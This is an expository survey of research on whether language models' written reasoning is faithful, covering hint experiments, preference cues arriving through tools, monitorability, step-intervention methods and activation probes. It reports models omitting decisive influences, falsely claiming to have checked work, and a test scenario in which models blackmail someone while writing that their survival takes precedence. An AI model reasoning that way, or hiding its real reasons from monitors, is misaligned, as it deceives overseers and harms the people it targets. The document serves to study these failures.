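In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for misleading reasoning in models' answers to ordinary questions, rather than questions designed to trigger it. They wrote 4,834 pairs of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", about things like film release dates and the locations of places. They asked 15 models each question ten times, in separate conversations. A model that answers yes to both questions in a pair, or no to both, has contradicted itself.

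Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the locations of the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered no again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Either explanation might seem plausible if read alone, but the model didn't apply the same rule to both questions.

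Random mistakes would also produce some contradictions, so Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that whole group of questions leaned toward yes or no by at least 5 percentage points.
- The question it did worse on had the opposite correct answer to that lean.

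GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning had the lowest rate, at 0.04%, or two pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous, so the differences among the models with the lowest rates probably mean little.

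Giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to 64,000 tokens for reasoning made it slightly less consistent. With a smaller limit, it declined to answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions, often because it lacked the information. With the larger limit, this fell to 6.5%, and the model sometimes invented reasons to answer yes or no.

Rewording a question might cause the model to recall a different fact, so the contradictions don't prove that it settled on an answer first and then looked for reasons. In about half of the unfaithful pairs from a typical model, the facts changed between the two questions but the type of argument didn't, which could fit this explanation. But in 18% of the pairs, the model used the same facts and argued differently, which a difference in recall can't explain.

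Contradictory answers are evidence that something the written steps don't mention, such as a preference for answering no, affected the result. Consistent answers show only that this bias didn't appear, and Arcuschin and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

They found a different problem in 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One asks for which positive integers *n* there are positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* such that

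$$2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n.$$

The correct answer is *n* = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended reasoning, tried *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 for *n* = 2 and found that no integer *c* worked. It then wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every *n* from 2 upward, but no such examination appears in the text. In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step obviously invalid.

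Arcuschin and colleagues call these steps unfaithful illogical shortcuts. When they had models solve the affected problems again, 65% of the new solutions contained a shortcut, compared with 18.8% of solutions overall, so the shortcuts weren't random slips. For all three developers tested, reasoning models took fewer shortcuts than their ordinary counterparts. But the text may not always hide the real reasoning. Claude may have had only one failed example and a guess to go on, in which case the text shows roughly what happened, except for the false claim that it checked the rest. A step verifier could catch that claim without any information about the model's internal computation.

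### The dispute over what an omission means

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue from results like these that written reasoning is "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability." They call an explanation faithful only if it is sound, has a causal effect on the answer, and discloses everything relevant that caused the answer. By that standard, an explanation is unfaithful if it omits one hint that influenced the answer, or if it includes an arithmetic error that the model relied on.

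They also describe silent corrections. For example, a model might calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, and later use 13 without comment. Carrying the 16 forward would give the wrong answer, so the model must have obtained the 13 in some way the text doesn't show.

They are concerned that people already rely on written reasoning to understand how models work. In a sample of 1,000 papers that used written reasoning, they estimate that 244 presented it as a way of interpreting the model, including 16 of the 42 medical papers. They recommend that researchers keep using it to communicate if they wish, but not treat it as an adequate explanation without further checks.

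Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint experiments count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A model runs many operations in parallel, and any readable account of them must leave some out. The paper argues only that omitting a hint doesn't prove written reasoning unfaithful; it doesn't claim that all written reasoning is faithful.

Zaman and Srivastava's 2025 preprint reproduces the discouraging result. With three small models and three kinds of hint, the reasoning didn't mention the hint for at least 80% of the answers that switched. But when the researchers made one of the models unlearn individual steps, they found that at least half of the flagged explanations they could examine contained a step that mattered to the model's answer.

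They then asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. For each question, they drew 128 responses and kept those that switched to the hinted option. If *n* responses switched and *c* of them mentioned the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen responses mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right],$$

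averaged over questions. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the other two hints, extra attempts made little difference. One of these put the answer in metadata, and the other marked it with black squares, both in worked examples and in the question itself.

Zaman and Srivastava interpret a rising score as a sign of incompleteness and a flat one as a sign of genuine unfaithfulness. The formula doesn't really support that distinction, because the score rises with more samples whenever a model sometimes mentions the hint. If 10 out of 100 switched responses mention it, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.84, though 90 of the 100 explanations omit it. An auditor with a single explanation needs faithful@1. Faithful@16 is useful to someone who can rerun the model, since reading 16 explanations may reveal an influence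 that any one of them would probably omit.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Hint experiments give good evidence that written reasoning often omits something that decided the answer, and Zaman and Srivastava don't dispute this. They argue that the model may still have used the steps it wrote, and counting mentions of the hint can't rule that out. An auditor can accept both findings by asking separately whether the model used the written steps and whether those steps are complete.

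### How an unmentioned hint can act through the steps

A model may leave a hint out of its written steps because mentioning it doesn't help the model reach an answer. Writing down an intermediate result or a remembered fact gives the model something to build on, so training that rewards correct answers will tend to favor such steps. Stating that a professor prefers option B rarely helps in this way, so the model may use the hint without mentioning it, even if it never learned to conceal hints in training.

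On this account, the hint influences the reasoning throughout. The model becomes somewhat more likely to mention a fact that supports option B, and somewhat less likely to write "wait" after a weak argument for B. Over dozens of sentences, these small changes could add up to a different answer. The influence would be very hard to detect by reading, because no single sentence needs to look strange.

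Zaman and Srivastava provide some evidence for this by separating two routes from the hint to the answer. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability that the model chooses the hinted option when given question *x* and written steps *c*, and let *x<sub>h</sub>* and *c<sub>h</sub>* be the question with the hint and the steps the model writes in response to it. The direct effect comes from adding the hint while keeping the original steps. The indirect effect comes from replacing the steps while keeping the original question:

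$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)].$$

For example, suppose the model chooses the hinted option with probability 0.10 when it sees neither the hint nor the new steps. If adding the hint alone raises this to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If adding the new steps alone raises it to 0.35, the indirect effect is 0.25.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, although the written steps didn't mention the professor. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata hint, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares. This makes sense because metadata reveals the answer, while a pattern of squares is subtler.

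The indirect effect shows that the steps can carry the hint's influence, but not that they did so in the original run. If the model's answer was already fixed as option B before it wrote a persuasive case for B, that case would probably still raise the probability of B when given to the model with the original question. The nudging account seems likely for some omitted hints, but it fits less well where the direct effect dominates, or where the steps support one answer and the model abruptly gives another.

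### Correct explanations that omit the decisive evidence

If a hint can lead a model to write a valid argument, checking the argument won't expose the hint. Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie (2026), in *Correct but Incomplete*, tested this by including the correct answer with a question, presented as the user's guess. They used six small open models and questions in arithmetic, science and general knowledge. They took 30 cases from each model in which its answer was wrong without the guess and right with it.

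Depending on the model, 90% to 100% of the explanations didn't mention the guess, and 36% to 59% of those were logically correct. Across all six models, 173 explanations omitted the guess, and 87 of them were logically correct. A perfect step verifier would approve all 87 without indicating that the answer had depended on the guess.

Richards and colleagues say that this shows such explanations exist, but not how common they are in ordinary use. One person labeled all the cases. Any change to a prompt can also alter some answers, so a few of the switches may have had little to do with the content of the guess. The experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that these valid arguments did not produce the answers, because they didn't test whether the models used the steps. The guess could have steered a model toward a valid argument, which the model then followed.

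They suggest relying more on systems that work through recorded actions, such as searches and calculations, because an auditor at least knows the system carried those out. As with VeriTrail, though, the record wouldn't show whether the model used the results.

### Influences that arrive through tools

Models working as agents read emails, documents and search results, any of which might sway an answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, using a set of 5,100 test prompts called FACE-Eval. In one scenario, the model answers a question about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. It also receives evidence of the user's political views, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The evidence is either a plain summary of those views or raw material, such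 as a browsing history, from which the model has to infer them.

The test is stricter than most hint experiments. Repeating the user's preference isn't enough, and the written reasoning has to state an intention to tailor the answer to it. If *F* is the share of answers that match the preference and *V* is the share of those whose reasoning states this intention, the rate of unstated adoption is

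$$U = F(1 - V).$$

A model with *F* = 0.5 and *V* = 0.6 would have an unstated adoption rate, *U*, of 0.2. The distinction between *U* and *V* matters because a model that rarely follows the preference can have a very low *V* and still have a low *U*.

All 15 open-weight models stated their intention less often when the preference came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The difference in *V* ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Unstated adoption was also higher for tools in every model, by 0.03 to 0.21. Raw material generally led to more unstated adoption than summaries did. The gap in *V* remained when models rated the two versions as about equally clear, so difficulty in reading the raw material doesn't seem to be the whole reason.

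Some of these answers may match the preference by chance. Each scenario appears with both opposing preferences, so a model that ignored them and took the same side each time would match half the time. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only cases where the model didn't commit to a side when the cue was absent. Chance matches could still explain part of the difference between tools and users, because a model that gives less weight to tool results would have fewer intentions to state.

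When Gema and colleagues told the models to name their sources and explain how each one affected the answer, the gap between tools and users narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message. Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by 0.07 at most. More reasoning helped the two GPT-OSS models, but DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling showed no comparable improvement.

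Gema and colleagues also asked GPT-5.6 Luna to identify which answers from the largest model in each of the eight families had adopted a preference. Its AUROC was 0.71 to 0.73 when it saw both the answer and the reasoning. Seeing the reasoning added 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference came from the user and made no detectable difference when it came from a tool. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, gained slightly more from the reasoning. For this task, an auditor would learn almost as much from the conversation and the final answer alone.

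### Models that need to write less

These experiments mostly use questions that a model could answer without writing its steps. This seems less peculiar to the tests as models improve, because they can answer more questions this way. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two properties that could make written reasoning less useful to a monitor: how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, and how well it can control what that reasoning contains.

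Pachocki and colleagues found that models perform better without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text generated by other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. OpenAI already tests for some of this before release, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers monitorability in ordinary conditions separately from the model's ability to control its written reasoning or evade a monitor.

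Even if a model can solve a problem without writing any steps, it may still use the ones it writes for a particular answer. Changing one of those steps and letting the model continue gives more direct evidence of whether it used them.

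## Finding which steps the answer depends on by changing them

Many explainability tools score the words of the prompt rather than the written steps. An auditor is likely to see these scores first, because most are easy to compute and display, but they show little about how the model got from the question to the answer.

### Scores for input words

An input attribution method gives each word in the prompt a number for its influence on the answer. Gradient methods calculate how quickly the answer's probability changes as the numbers representing a word change. A common version is

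$$g_i = e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} \log p(y \mid x),$$

where *e<sub>i</sub>* is the vector for word *i*, *x* is the whole prompt and *y* is the answer. The score describes the effect of a tiny change, which may be quite different from the effect of deleting the word.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, do use deletion. The value of word *i* is the average change in the answer's probability when that word joins a group *S* of the other words:

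$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\right]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* words, and *f*(*S*) is the probability of the answer when only the words in *S* remain. As an invented example, suppose we vary only "15%" and "80" in the question "what is 15% of 80, plus 8?", and the model answers 20 with probability 0 when both are missing, 0.1 with "15%" alone, 0.2 with "80" alone and 0.9 with both. Adding "15%" raises the probability by 0.1 when "80" is missing and by 0.7 when it is present, so the value of "15%" is the average, 0.4. Adding "80" raises it by 0.2 or 0.8, so its value is 0.5. The two values add up to the full 0.9. The number of possible groups doubles with every extra word, so for long prompts the software has to estimate the average from a sample.

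Attention maps display a layer's attention weights. A large weight doesn't mean that anything later in the model used the information.

None of these scores can reconstruct a reasoning path, because they don't show what the model did with the words or in what order. The model could multiply 80 by 0.15, add 10% and 5%, or recall the answer from training, and "15%", "80" and "8" would matter in each case. The intermediate result, 12, can't receive a score because it isn't in the prompt. Input scores are more useful for spotting omissions. If a professor's opinion gets a high score but doesn't appear in the written reasoning, an auditor can test whether the answer depends on that opinion.

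Once the model has written a step, that step is part of its input, so researchers can score steps in the same ways. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for sentences that receive unusually high attention from later text. Each layer runs several parallel attention calculations, called heads, and some heads concentrated on a few earlier sentences, often ones where the model made a plan, expressed doubt or checked its work. These sentences tended to have more effect on later ones, but the correlation was only 0.22. Bogdan and colleagues warn that attention weights don't measure causes, and they then change the reasoning itself.

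### A score for a single step

Researchers commonly change a step by deleting it, corrupting it (for example, by altering a number), paraphrasing it, or resampling it, which means having the model write something else at that point. They then either make the model answer immediately or let it continue reasoning.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, corrupt numbers and ask for an immediate answer. They point out that altering one step can give a misleading result if another step supports the same answer. Their True-Thinking Score therefore tests each step twice, once after the original earlier steps and once after altered ones:

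$$\mathrm{TTS}(s) = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y^*\mid C,s)-P(y^*\mid C,s')\big| + \big|P(y^*\mid C',s)-P(y^*\mid C',s')\big|\Big)$$

Here *s* is the step, *s'* is the altered step, *C* is the set of earlier steps, *C'* is the same set with altered numbers, and *y*\* is the model's answer after its full reasoning. A score of 0 means that altering the step made no difference in either test, and the maximum score is 1.

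The table applies the formula to a four-step solution of the 15% question, using invented probabilities. Each pair shows the probability that the model answers 20 with the step as written, then with the step altered.

| Step | Earlier steps original | Earlier steps altered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 10% of 80 is 8. | 0.30, 0.26 | 0.30, 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 2. 5% is 4, so 15% is 12. | 0.70, 0.20 | 0.55, 0.15 | 0.45 |
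| 3. 12 plus 8 is 20. | 0.95, 0.35 | 0.80, 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 4. Check: 0.15 × 80 + 8 is 20. | 0.97, 0.95 | 0.72, 0.06 | 0.34 |

For step 3, the differences are 0.60 and 0.70, which average 0.65. Step 4, which is a check, shows why the formula needs both tests. When the three earlier steps are correct, spoiling the check barely changes the probability of the right answer, so the check would appear useless with only this test. When the earlier steps contain errors, the check raises that probability from 0.06 to 0.72. Step 1 is true but has almost no effect on the answer. Its two tests are identical because it has no earlier steps to alter.

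Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores decorative. They tested three small open reasoning models, mostly on competition mathematics. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the average score for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was about 0.03. Only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7. The same solutions contained both high-scoring and low-scoring steps, so calling a whole chain of thought genuine or fake would be too crude.

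Some decorative steps looked like careful checking. About 12% of the Qwen model's self-checks and 21% of the smallest model's scored below 0.005. In some examples, the researchers altered the numbers before a correct self-check but left the check unchanged, and the model gave a wrong answer despite it. A step verifier would rightly mark the check as correct.

### Where in the chain steps matter

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use a related measure to ask whether early steps matter more than late ones. For each problem, they calculate a margin, *LD*, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its highest raw score for a wrong one, divided by a constant that makes different models comparable. They then corrupt one step, remove everything after it, and calculate the margin again:

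$$\mathrm{NLDD} = \frac{LD_{\mathrm{clean}} - LD_{\mathrm{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\mathrm{clean}}|} \times 100$$

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the normalized logit difference decay (NLDD) is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the NLDD is −50, which means the model became more confident in the right answer after someone corrupted its reasoning.

Gemma 2 9B solved 99% of logic puzzles about invented creatures correctly, with an average NLDD of −52.5. On the same puzzles, the average NLDD was 20.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 84.3 for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B. All three models depended heavily on their steps for school arithmetic problems, with NLDD scores from 61.5 to 96.7.

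Ye and colleagues conclude that a step's influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, and that later steps add little or even do harm. Their results don't fit that range well. On the logic puzzles, which have 16 steps, influence peaked at step 16 for two of the three models, so there were no later steps to measure. On the arithmetic problems, it peaked at step 5 or 6 out of 8. They also acknowledge that when the rest of the chain is removed, a low score can mean either that the model didn't rely on a step or that the steps before it were already enough. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps had higher scores on average. This evidence doesn't justify skipping the end of a chain in an audit.

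### Letting the model continue

Asking for an immediate answer gives little credit to a step that matters only because of what the model does next. Bogdan and colleagues measured this by resampling. They took ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and used one correct and one incorrect solution to each. At every sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. They kept the runs in which the replacement sentence meant something different from the original, and calculated

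$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\right],$$

where *A* is the final answer with the original sentence *S<sub>i</sub>*, and *A'* is the final answer when a different sentence *T<sub>i</sub>* takes its place. *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

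In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by reasoning that five digits at four bits each make 20 bits. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, only three bits, so the answer is 19. The chance of reaching the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model started converting the number to decimal. Making the model answer immediately after sentence 13 doesn't reveal that sentence's importance, because the model has chosen a calculation but hasn't done it yet.

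The same difference appeared across the 20 solutions. Calculations seemed most important with immediate answers, but plans and expressions of doubt mattered more than calculations or recalled facts with resampling, presumably because the model's plan often determines the calculation. This difference affects how to read Zhao and colleagues' low percentages, because a sentence like number 13 would probably get a low True-Thinking Score. They call a step "decorative" if it hardly changes what the model would answer at that moment, which is a narrower claim than calling the step useless.

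Resampling can also miss sentences the model uses. If every continuation ends in the same answer, every sentence gets an importance of zero. Bogdan and colleagues therefore chose problems the model sometimes got wrong. The method also takes a lot of compute. Their average solution had 144 sentences, so 100 continuations from each would mean generating over 14,000 partial solutions for one answer.

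### Mapping which steps depend on which

An auditor may want to know where a particular false step came from, and not only whether it affected the answer. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, present a cheaper method for this, AttriCoT. It splits the question and the response into units, such as sentences. It removes one unit, runs the model over the remaining text without generating anything new, and records how probable each later unit still is. After repeating this for every unit, it fits the equation

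$$\log P(y_t) \approx \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\, I(x_s) + \sum_{\tau<t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, I(y_\tau) + \gamma_t,$$

where *I* is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is missing, *x* stands for units of the question, and *y* for units of the response. Each *β* estimates how much an earlier step contributed to the wording of a later one. When AttriCoT removes only one unit at a time, *β* is in effect just the drop in log probability, averaged over the words of the later unit. If deleting "15% of 80 is 12" makes "12 plus 8 is 20" much less probable, the link between them is strong.

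Wei and colleagues tested the rankings by removing the highest-ranked units and measuring how far the probability of the later unit fell. A higher total means a better ranking. On school arithmetic problems with a Llama-based reasoning model, AttriCoT scored 231. A method from *Thought Anchors*, which blocks all attention to a sentence, scored 196. The model's own ranking of its steps scored 89, or 107 when it was given an example to follow. AttriCoT scored highest in nearly every combination of four models and five sets of questions. Some of that advantage is built in, since the test measures almost the same thing as AttriCoT. Still, the gap suggests that a model's own ranking is poor evidence of which steps mattered.

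AttriCoT assumes that the steps' contributions add together, so it can't represent two steps that each make the other unnecessary. It also measures how a step affects the probability of the particular words that followed, even though the model might have reached the same result in different words.

### Changing activations at the written steps

Researchers can also leave the text alone and change the activations. In activation patching, they run a model on two inputs, copy activations from one run into the other at chosen words and layers, and see what happens to the answer. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, apply this to written reasoning as a whole. They run a model with and without its reasoning, then overwrite the activations at the reasoning words with activations from the run that had none. If the answer depends on what the model holds at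 those positions, its log probability should drop. As a control, they do the same at an equal number of randomly chosen other words. Their CoT Mediation Index for layer *ℓ* is

$$\mathrm{CMI}_\ell = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\mathrm{CoT}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{control}})}{\Delta_{\mathrm{CoT}} + \Delta_{\mathrm{control}}},$$

where each Δ is a drop in log probability. They set the index to zero when both drops are tiny. With invented drops of 0.6 at the reasoning words and 0.2 at the control words, it would be 0.5.

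On 20 general-knowledge questions that require several inferences, most models' scores, averaged over layers, were close to zero. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082, while the much larger Phi-4, which lacks the same reasoning training, scored 0.0065. Qwen3-4B scored 0.0000. The samples are very small, and a score of zero doesn't prove that the model answered without using its reasoning. As Sathyanarayanan and colleagues explain, an early layer may already have copied the useful information from the reasoning to other words, so overwriting the reasoning words in a later layer would have no effect.

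In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) reach a much more favorable conclusion about arithmetic, that the written reasoning faithfully reflects the internal computation. They gave models controlled problems with several steps and checked when the answer became readable from the activations. It was not yet readable when the models finished reading the question, and the models computed the intermediate results and the answer while writing the steps. Changing the activations at the written steps changed the answer, whereas changing them at the question did not. The team first reported these experiments in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024).

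These findings can be reconciled because a model can recall a fact about history but is unlikely to recall the answer to a newly made chain of sums. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also saw higher scores on arithmetic problems that needed more computation. The result from Kudo and colleagues is therefore good evidence that models can reason through their written steps, and do so when there is little alternative. It doesn't extend to a medical question whose answer the model may already be able to recall.

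Zhao and colleagues edited a model's activations to change whether it relied on a step. They averaged the activations at steps with very high scores, subtracted the average at steps with a score of zero, and added the difference to a step the model had been ignoring. The chosen steps contained an error, so if the model began to use them, its correct answer should have become wrong. On one set of competition problems, the Qwen model's answer became wrong in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random change of the same size and 6% for a large increase in attention to the step. The reverse test, making a model ignore a harmful step, is less convincing. For a Llama model on another set of problems, the method worked in 54% of cases, but random changes worked in 48%.

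### Why different interventions give different verdicts

If an answer survives a corrupted step, the model may never have used that step, or it may have recovered from the corruption. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) measure how often models recover. They interrupted nine open reasoning models at five points in solutions that had originally been correct, and made one of seven changes. Some changes were harmless, such as a paraphrase, while others inserted random characters, an unrelated Wikipedia passage or a made-up mathematical fact. They then let the model continue eight times.

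The models usually still reached the right answer in most of the eight attempts, though larger models did better and early changes did more damage. Recovery often began with an expression of doubt, such as "wait", and could more than triple the length of the reasoning. The study selected problems that all nine models could solve, which favors recovery. Also, at least one planted error was actually correct. The "incorrect" step in the published example just repeats the question's condition that putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 12 less than nine times the original number.

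Paraphrasing lowered accuracy, even though researchers often use it as a control that should be harmless. The paraphrases removed many of the expressions of doubt that help models catch mistakes. If an answer changes after a step is paraphrased, the facts in that step may not be the reason.

If a model corrects an altered step later in its reasoning, an unchanged answer doesn't show that it ignored the reasoning. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the logic of the first step in a GPT-4o agent's reasoning and let the agent continue. The answer stayed essentially the same for 92% of general-knowledge questions, 96% of science questions and 20% of mathematics questions. Khanzadeh calls the reasoning "theater", but also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in later steps and returned to its original view, as one would hope from a system that reads its own reasoning.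 The percentages are rough at best, because the paper gives the experiment's size as 500 questions in one place and 30 traces in another.

Edited text can also be too unnatural to have its normal effect. In *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), models faced a test scenario in which they might blackmail someone. The researchers tried to discourage this by inserting a sentence that expressed, for example, doubt or an ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or taken from other runs had little effect on the rate of blackmail. When the researchers sampled many possible next sentences from the model and chose one with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and some sentences eliminated the blackmail. Their better fit with the context might not be the only reason, since sampled sentences may also add details that the handwritten ones lack.

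Macar and colleagues found that simple deletion can also fail because the model may write the same idea again a few sentences later. They resampled until the idea stayed out of the whole run and counted the attempts. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail were harder to remove and had a larger effect. A reader would probably have taken the remarks about survival as the motive.

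A model can also respond to an edit internally, before it writes another word. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Schrödinger's CoT* with GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They used 256 additions of three-digit numbers, all with reasoning in the same format. In a typical edit, they changed 511 to 611 in the step "511 + 30 =" and checked whether the model wrote 641 or the original 541. Across the steps they tested, the model followed the edit 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the total into its last sentence, it followed the edit about half the time.

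They then let the model continue and read 60 of the results. The model openly corrected the error in 44 and carried it through to a wrong answer in two. In eight, it reasoned with the error but still gave the right answer. In the other six, it added unusual steps that cancelled the error. For instance, after an edit changed 100 to 500, the model wrote that 252 + 175 equals 252 + 500 − 325, which is true but isn't how it would normally add 175.

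Whether a step appeared to matter also depended on which layer was changed. For one addition step, Kang and colleagues changed the activations at the edited number one layer at a time. In layers 5 to 19, the model mostly followed the edit. In earlier or later layers, it mostly kept its original result. Their explanation is that early layers detect the inconsistency and direct attention elsewhere, while by the late layers the model has already computed its result.

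To test this, they edited the same step but forced the model to use attention patterns from unedited runs. The model then followed the edit 73.3% of the time, up from 21.1% when attention could adjust freely. Using attention patterns from other edited runs gave only 14.7%, so freezing attention alone doesn't cause the increase. The edit seems to have shifted the model away from a step it would otherwise have used. If so, editing the text alone, the simplest and most common test, greatly underestimated how much this model relied on its reasoning.

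These experiments used one easy kind of problem, but the underlying difficulty is general. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when researchers disable one part of a model, other parts can compensate. They also cite the opposite error, in which changing an activation that normally has no effect activates a pathway the model doesn't ordinarily use. Forcing attention patterns could have some of that effect, so 73.3% isn't necessarily the true rate.

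### What dependence proves

If changing a step changes the answer, the step affects the answer, directly or indirectly, under the conditions of the test. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence, because the model may have corrected the edit, reached the answer by another route or used another step with the same content, or the edit may have been poorly made. The evidence is strongest when the model might plausibly have written the replacement itself and the answer changes as the replacement implies, for example when changing 12 to 14 changes the answer from 20 to 22. A change to an unrelated answer may only mean that the edit disrupted the model's reasoning.

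A step can influence the answer without being true. The model's chance of success fell while it pursued the false claim about 20 bits, but some of the correct self-checks that Zhao and colleagues studied had no effect. An auditor who keeps only the influential steps could discard true statements and keep the hallucination that caused the error.

A step can also be true and influential without being a good reason. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an information technology job. Statements about qualities unrelated to the job, such as speaking both English and Spanish, often made the model less likely to offer an interview. No step verifier would flag such a statement, and a dependence test would confirm that the model used it, but neither checks whether it should count against the candidate.

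Reasoning can also be incomplete even when the answer depends on it, because a hint the model never mentions can influence which steps it writes. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model wrote after seeing such a hint and gave it to the same model without the hint, adding one sentence at a time. The hinted answer generally became gradually more likely as they added sentences.

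## Detecting false steps from the model's internal activations

Changing a step can show that the answer depends on it, but not whether the step is true. It also requires running the model again, sometimes thousands of times. A probe is a small classifier that estimates from the activations whether a step is false. It takes much less compute and can run while the model is still writing. In principle, it could catch a false step that looks plausible in the text, provided that the activations for false steps differ recognizably from those for true ones.

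### How to build a probe

A researcher has a model reason through a set of questions and saves the activations at one layer for every step. A step contains many tokens, so the researcher combines their activations into one vector, often by averaging them, or keeps only the last one. Each step also needs a label, here 1 for false and 0 for correct, from a person or model that has read it. The researcher then fits a classifier, usually a logistic regression:

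$$p(\text{false} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to fit the labels, with a penalty for large weights. In an invented example, the activation has only two entries, 1.2 and −0.5, the weights are 2 and 1, and the constant is −1. The sum is 2.4 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.9, and σ(0.9) is about 0.71, so the probe gives the step a 71% chance of being false. Real activations have thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same.

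The probe then needs to be tested on new questions, because steps from the same solution have similar activations and a probe tested on a solution it has partly seen can score well just by identifying the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this by dividing the questions into five groups and testing on each group a probe trained on the other four. The best layer to probe also varies by task. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), which uses probes only as a baseline, reports searching all 32 layers of a Llama model separately for each task.

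Because the formula is a weighted sum, the probe can only detect a property that lies along a fairly consistent direction in the activations. It may miss one that the model encodes in a more complicated way. The probe will also use any difference between the labeled groups that helps it separate them. If the false steps in the training set tend to come from harder problems, the probe may learn to recognize hard problems. As Ye and colleagues point out, even a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

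In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on 100 mathematics problems to predict whether a whole solution had reached a wrong answer. On 200 new problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.953 for a small Qwen model. Comparing five attempts at each problem gave 0.823, and asking the model how confident it was gave 0.674. When its solution was wrong, the model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 on average. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors internally while expressing confidence in their answers.

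### Following errors through long reasoning

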